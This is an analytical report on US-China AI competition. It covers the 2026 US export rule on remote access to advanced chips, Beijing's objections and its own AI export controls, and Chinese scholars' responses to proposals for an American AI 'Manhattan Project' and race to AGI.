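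The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 clearly tightened US export controls. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been able to rent them in foreign data centres. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers. The bureau sees a high risk that chips sent to these five countries will be diverted to unauthorised users.

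The bureau again cited security, writing that large amounts of computing power could train models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage, disinformation and "algorithmic theft". Ng and Chan report that American politicians and companies, including Anthropic, had already accused Chinese developers of extracting technology from American models, and that Beijing called the charge "groundless". But John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the CCP, also welcomed the rule because it would "protect America's lead in the AI race", in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

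China's foreign and commerce ministries both replied on 17 November. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry condemned "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to govern what companies do in other countries. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry complained of interference in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It also said the rule departed from an understanding between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures.

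These measures were better targets for China's objection than a simple refusal to sell. Indonesia had joined WAICO as a founding member four months before the United States put it on the list of five. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) records that Thailand's prime minister had spoken at the opening of the Shanghai conference. Chinese diplomats now have an example to cite when they tell such governments that American controls restrict their countries' development too.

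The claim about "overstretching" is harder to judge, because the same cluster of chips can train one model for hospitals and another for cyberattacks. In their published replies of October 2022, September 2025 and November 2026, the spokespeople do not dispute that advanced chips have military uses. This would be hard to deny, since the State Council planned for military uses of AI in 2017. American officials exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, from the remote-access rule, which suggests some effort to avoid restricting ordinary business, but they had no comparable way to exempt a general-purpose model.

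Sullivan's and Moolenaar's remarks support the Chinese suspicion that Washington wants to keep China behind as well as deny chips to its army. An American official could answer that a lead in AI is itself a matter of national security, and the State Council reasoned similarly in its 2017 plan. The two governments therefore largely agree that AI is a security matter, but Chinese officials have not offered a test for distinguishing legitimate security concerns from overstretched ones.

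### China's own restrictions

On 16 October 2026, a month before Guo's complaint, China itself proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes these as tools that Beijing considers vital to national security.

The Chinese reply came through Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV. The account said foreigners could go on using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the controls would apply only to transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account also announced that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and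 licensing them overseas. It said AI companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual", as quoted in Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

This is a fair answer to fears that Beijing would cut off foreign customers, and the registrations suggest that officials do not mean to stop all exports, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of inconsistency. A country that can use a Chinese model only through a website depends on a company in China to keep the service running. To build the independent capability that the global plan promises, it needs a copy of the model on its own servers, and Beijing wants more control over that kind of transfer.

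In July 2026 China's commerce ministry reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss controls on both closed and open models. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, attributes the talks to worry about what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* points out that such limits could undermine Beijing's claim that its open models help lower-income countries develop.

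Ten days after the first reports of the talks, Xi told the Shanghai conference to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Schaefer takes this to mean that China is not yet ready to give up open models, even though they become riskier to release as they improve and companies that spend more on training will want to charge for the results. Arcesati finds it unclear whether officials are considering limits because they fear dangerous AI or because they fear losing know-how to foreigners.

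If Beijing withholds a model because it could help criminals attack power grids, that fits Xi's warning about control, and few people would call it unjust. But then the principle that AI is a shared good has an exception for danger, and the dispute with Washington is about how wide that exception should be. If Beijing withholds a model to protect a commercial lead, it is doing what it accuses the Americans of doing.

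Another objection is that China gains from its generosity. Schaefer calls the popularity of Chinese open models a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency" on Chinese technology, and sees WAICO as a way to steer developing countries towards that technology. A downloaded model keeps working whatever Beijing decides, so the dependence would come more from updates, cloud services and equipment.

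Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that China would put its promises of equality and diversity above its political preferences. Costigan's example is Taiwan, which is building its own language model from government data, traditional Chinese characters and the languages of its ethnic minorities, partly to avoid relying on Chinese models. Costigan writes that it is hard to imagine Beijing supporting this, however often it calls for respect for other cultures. Even so, Costigan thinks China's offer probably carries weight in the majority of countries, which have no leading AI companies of their own.

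Researchers at Fudan University, who do not speak for the government, have answered the charge of dependence most directly. They write that cooperation aims to help developing countries build lasting AI capabilities without creating a new technological dependence. They also argue that export controls and technology alliances leave smaller countries with fewer choices. In their view, real cooperation requires local computing infrastructure, models for languages with little training data, and tools for testing safety, not just equipment purchases, platform access or short training courses. By that standard, Xi's 5,000 training places are only a beginning, and the regional centres will be more useful if they leave host countries with computers and models they can run themselves.

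## Chinese answers to the idea of an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress proposed a race to artificial general intelligence along the lines of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. A year later, the White House compared one of its own programmes to the Manhattan Project. The fullest Chinese answers come from scholars rather than government spokespeople. Some reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology, while others want China to pool its own resources for AI or to borrow ideas from nuclear arms control.

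### The American proposal

An AI Manhattan Project is the first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the annual report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). The commission wants Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to get the United States to AGI first. The government would sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of all others in American defence procurement.

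Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios in February 2025 that the Apollo and Manhattan projects had also relied on contracts with industry. So the commissioners were thinking more of publicly funded private companies than of a secret laboratory.

The commission's goal is vaguer than its method. It defines AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), published in the newsletter Obsolete, points out that these are two different standards. The makers of the atomic bomb knew on the day of the first test that it worked, but under the commission's definition, American companies could match people at everything and still not know whether they had finished.

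President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025, and the White House likened its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which combines American energy and science resources on a national platform and uses AI to seek scientific breakthroughs. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026), in *从技术到权力*, see the mission as part of Trump's shift from treating AI as a tool to treating it as a component of state power. They write that China is able and willing to take a different path from American "technological hegemonism".

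The Genesis Mission is closer to Chinese policy than the "Manhattan Project" label suggests. Its large scientific models and shared datasets are also part of China's AI+ initiative, which lists science as its first field. The mission is a programme for adopting AI in laboratories, and it has much less to do with a race to AGI than the commission's proposal does.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Jacob Helberg, another of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Obsolete searched the commission's nearly 800-page report for evidence and found AGI mentioned only in the recommendations.

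The USCC report has plenty of evidence that China wants to catch up in AI, including the 2017 plan, the AI+ initiative and an estimate that state-led investment in semiconductors had passed 150 billion dollars since 2014. In October 2023, Chinese departments set a target of raising the country's total computing power by about half within two years. But a country needs chips and data centres both to put AI into factories and to train an AGI, so this evidence doesn't show which of the two China is pursuing.

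A few enormous training runs, unusual secrecy, or an official with orders to deliver AGI by a certain date would be better evidence of a race. The commission's own findings are evidence against one. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models by June 2024, and Robin Li, the head of Baidu, complained that so many models wasted computing power. The state was also building a national computing network, partly to give more users access to computing power.

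Obsolete reprints a comment by the writer Gwern summarising what the physicist Steve Hsu heard from investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu had long promoted Chinese science, yet he found no Chinese Manhattan Project. By Gwern's account, China's leaders were more concerned about chips, Taiwan and demographics, and people expected to copy any American breakthrough within a few years and sell it more cheaply. These second-hand impressions date from 2024, before the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want now.

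Kuiken told Axios that Americans should assume China may surprise them at any time and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to warn them. This is a reasonable argument for taking precautions, and DeepSeek did surprise many people. But the argument would justify the project whatever China was doing, so it can't support Helberg's claim.

The closest thing to an official Chinese reply is China's repeated general statement that it does not engage in an AI arms race with other countries. Qi Haotian of Peking University quotes this statement in Tsinghua University's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), but adds that in practice neither the Chinese nor the US government is willing to show weakness in military AI. The statement is about weapons, so China could keep to it and still race to AGI.

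Talk of an AI race can also help to start one. *美国“星际之门项目”对我国 AI发展带来的挑战与启示*, which Li and Yang (2025) wrote for a project commissioned by China's science ministry, discusses Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build data centres. It describes Stargate as a long-term American strategy to develop AGI, with the same priority as defence projects, contracts lasting several years and limits on foreign investors' board seats. All three of these features are among the commission's recommendations to Congress. Li and Yang seem to have merged Stargate with those recommendations, and so treated a proposal that Congress had not enacted as if it were already American policy.

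Citing the American example, they then advise China to set clear goals for AI and pool the resources of government, companies and universities. They want Chinese innovation to be "application-oriented", so their advice falls well short of a Chinese Manhattan Project. But it shows how an American proposal to race can become an argument in Beijing for concentrating resources.

### Why Su and Jia reject the nuclear comparison

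In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) object to comparing AI with nuclear technology at all. They mainly criticize people who want to control AI rather than race to build it. These include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants to restrict the spread of the most advanced AI; Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who looked to nuclear arms control for ways to prevent an AI arms race; and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who in July 2023 called for an AI agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But people who want to race often make the same comparison, and most of Su and Jia's reasoning applies to them too.

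They argue that the comparison rests on a theory that the country that first masters the leading technology of its age will overtake its rivals. To counter this theory, they cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who stresses how widely a technology spreads. Electricity took about 50 years to raise productivity. If AI is similar, a country that reached AGI first but kept it in a few laboratories could fall behind one that reached it later and used it widely.

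Su and Jia, who both teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, think AI spreads much more freely than nuclear technology. Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a limited set of uses. AI developers depend heavily on open-source work, and AI's value depends on where people apply it, so governments cannot fix its uses in advance without losing much of the benefit. Su and Jia think AI is more like solar power, drawing on the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who wrote in the 1970s that nuclear power needed central control while solar power suited looser organisation.

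Nuclear and AI risks also differ. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is, such as missing plutonium, but may not know where it is, which Su and Jia call "information asymmetry". They describe the problem with AI as "common ignorance", because neither regulators nor developers can say beforehand what will go wrong or where. For example, nobody could list in advance all the ways one model might fail in schools, banks and hospitals.

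Su and Jia also think the comparison wrongly applies Cold War assumptions to AI. The American and Soviet blocs traded little and mostly treated each other's gains as losses, whereas the American and Chinese economies depend on each other and many other countries have a say. They fear that talk of "winning" will push the two governments into a real arms race. Governments that remember the Non-Proliferation Treaty could make the race worse by hurrying to develop AI before similar limits arrive. Su and Jia accuse American hawks of using the comparison to build support for a harder line on China.

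Su and Jia's case is weakest for the most advanced models. They write that AI has a relatively low technical threshold and that export controls cannot fully contain it. This is true of copying an open model, but training a new one at the frontier takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which USCC notes are made almost exclusively by one Taiwanese company, and in that respect AI is closer to enriched uranium than to sunlight. Developers can also keep a trained model secret, and China's own export controls, proposed in October 2026, rest on the assumption that a government can hold some AI technology back.

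"Common ignorance" is not clearly an argument against strict control either. If nobody can foresee what a very powerful system will do, a government may sensibly want to restrict it until people know more.

Whether Su and Jia or the commissioners are right depends on whether AGI would spread as slowly as electricity did. Electricity took decades because factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors. An AGI that could plan such a rebuilding, write the software and train the staff might spread much faster, which would make building it first far more valuable. Even so, Gwern asks what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two before China caught up. The idea of a race is incomplete without an answer, since the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

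### Lu Chuanying's two paths to AGI

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai, writing in the same Tsinghua collection as Qi, agrees with the commissioners that the state cannot leave AGI to companies. He describes a debate between people who think researchers must first understand the basis of intelligence and people who expect to reach AGI with bigger models, more data and more computing power. He argues that both camps assume technology and profit will drive the work while the state only supports or regulates it.

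Lu thinks this assumption fails for AGI because nobody knows which technical route will work, when it will work or what it will do to society. Markets may commit to one route too early and leave society with the risks, so he calls AGI a strategic problem. He wants the state to organise money, computing power, data, talent and rules so that a long and uncertain search stays affordable, politically acceptable and reasonably safe. He does not want the state to pick the winning technology.

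He sees the two countries doing this in different ways.

| | Model-centred path (United States) | General infrastructure path (China) |
|---|---|---|
| View of AGI | The ultimate goal of technical innovation | A basic capability to build into national development |
| Main effort | Stronger models from a few large companies | Computing networks, data, places to use AI, coordination between departments |
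| Advantages | Fast innovation and global influence | Stability and control |
| Costs | Dependence on one technical route, disputes over concentrated computing and data, little room to change course | Rising coordination costs, uncertain speed of breakthroughs |

Lu argues that neither path is simply better. If bigger models stopped improving, American companies would be left with data centres built for an approach that had stalled. Stargate alone was to cost 500 billion dollars over four years. China would have lost less, because its factories and hospitals could keep using the models they had. But if bigger models kept improving until they reached AGI, China might have spread AI widely and still lack its most important form.

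Lu also writes that China's strategic documents have not explicitly put forward the concept of AGI. This is too strong as a statement about official vocabulary. According to the readout of an April 2023 meeting, the Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the term Lu uses for AGI, along with an environment for innovation and precautions against risk. But the term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and Su and Jia use it for the technology behind large language models. The Politburo may have meant only that technology, since it met five months after the release of ChatGPT.

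Lu's claim holds up better for official goals. The 2017 plan's three steps are about China's rank in AI and the size of its industry, and the numerical targets in the State Council's AI+ Opinions cover devices and agents. AGI is not among the 15th Five-Year Plan's 20 headline indicators. Chinese officials can therefore meet all these targets without bringing AGI closer.

Lu reads the global plan of July 2025 and the 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing as signs that China is building AGI capabilities into industry and diplomacy. But if every policy that spreads AI counts as a step towards AGI, no Chinese policy could show that he was wrong. He similarly traces the US pursuit of AGI to a report that the Obama administration published in 2016, though Cai and Wang describe that administration as treating AI much like other important technologies. Lu's two paths are useful for comparing how the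 countries direct their effort, but they are weak evidence that Chinese leaders are pursuing AGI at all.

### Nuclear history and the May 2026 agreement

Other Chinese scholars make the nuclear comparison when they write about war. Qi wants the Chinese and American governments to give military AI the same importance as nuclear weapons in their security talks. He calls the contest for military advantage in AI a typical zero-sum game, a description that Su and Jia reject for competition between the two countries in general. Qi warns that both countries could lose their security even if they win the race.

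His remedy is a channel inspired by the hotline between Washington and Moscow, with a deliberately small job. If an AI system seemed to have caused a dangerous incident, the two sides would quickly exchange a few facts:

- when it happened and which sectors it affected
- how confident they were about the source
- any signs that someone had disguised it
- what they had done to stop it spreading

They would leave blame for later. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University proposes a similar pause for fake videos and other AI-made material that could set off a diplomatic crisis. Dong notes that during the Cuban missile crisis, a crucial letter from Khrushchev to Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to decode, and that the two governments set up their hotline the following year.

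Qi and Dong borrow arms control and crisis management from the nuclear age. They don't ask for a crash programme, so one can accept their proposals and still reject a Manhattan Project for AI. But Chinese scholars clearly don't all share Su and Jia's objection to treating AI like a nuclear technology.

The two governments now have a chance to discuss such proposals. According to the foreword of the Tsinghua collection, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. Officials held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that people must keep control of nuclear weapons.

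Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, suggests extending this principle to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia. But he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. In the May agreement, the two countries agreed to talk but did not commit to slowing their work on AI.

### Why Chinese officials stress adoption

Officials may stress adoption because they believe in it, because they lack the chips for an American-style race, or because it sounds better abroad.

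The dates suggest that China's stated preference for spreading AI through industry is sincere. Chinese officials were already planning to do this in 2016, made it a large part of the 2017 plan and returned to it at the 2018 Politburo session. The broad American chip controls came only in October 2022, so they cannot have created the preference.

A shortage of computing power has probably strengthened it. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI notes that China has plenty of energy, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia and that its best ones use energy less efficiently. The estimate compares single sites, not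 the two countries' total capacity, but the size of the largest sites matters a great deal for training the largest models because it is harder to spread one training run across distant sites.

Lu has linked China's approach to American pressure. Lu and Cai (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, describe a Chinese model of development based on open source and low computing power. They argue that open source lets China draw on global knowledge and get round American restrictions, since people can share code without shipping hardware. Their main example is DeepSeek's R1, which they say took about a twentieth of the computing used to train GPT-4, an American model from 2023. In his June 2026 essay, Lu calls each country's path a rational choice given its institutions, stage of development and strategic goals, but the 2025 article explains more directly why a country short of chips would find China's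 path attractive.

Chip scarcity cannot fully explain China's emphasis on adoption, because adoption needs chips too. Running a model for millions of daily users takes a great deal of computing power. The State Council also called for ultra-large computing clusters in the AI+ Opinions. With more chips, Chinese officials would probably back larger training runs while continuing to promote adoption.

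The wish to make a good impression on foreigners explains the least. The State Council addressed its adoption targets to provinces and ministries, and local governments have spent heavily on them, so the targets are probably not meant mainly for a foreign audience. Su and Jia also wrote in Chinese for an academic journal. That motive explains more about what officials leave out when they address foreigners, above all the military uses in the 2017 plan, and about phrases such as "international public good". It may also have influenced Lu's even-handed tone, since his essay appeared in a collection meant to support the new talks with Washington.

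Belief in adoption therefore best explains the basic direction, while scarcity helps explain the emphasis on open models and low computing power since 2022. A better supply of Chinese chips would test this explanation. If officials then approved clusters on the scale of Colossus 2 and gave someone a deadline for AGI, Helberg's claim would look much stronger than it did in 2024.
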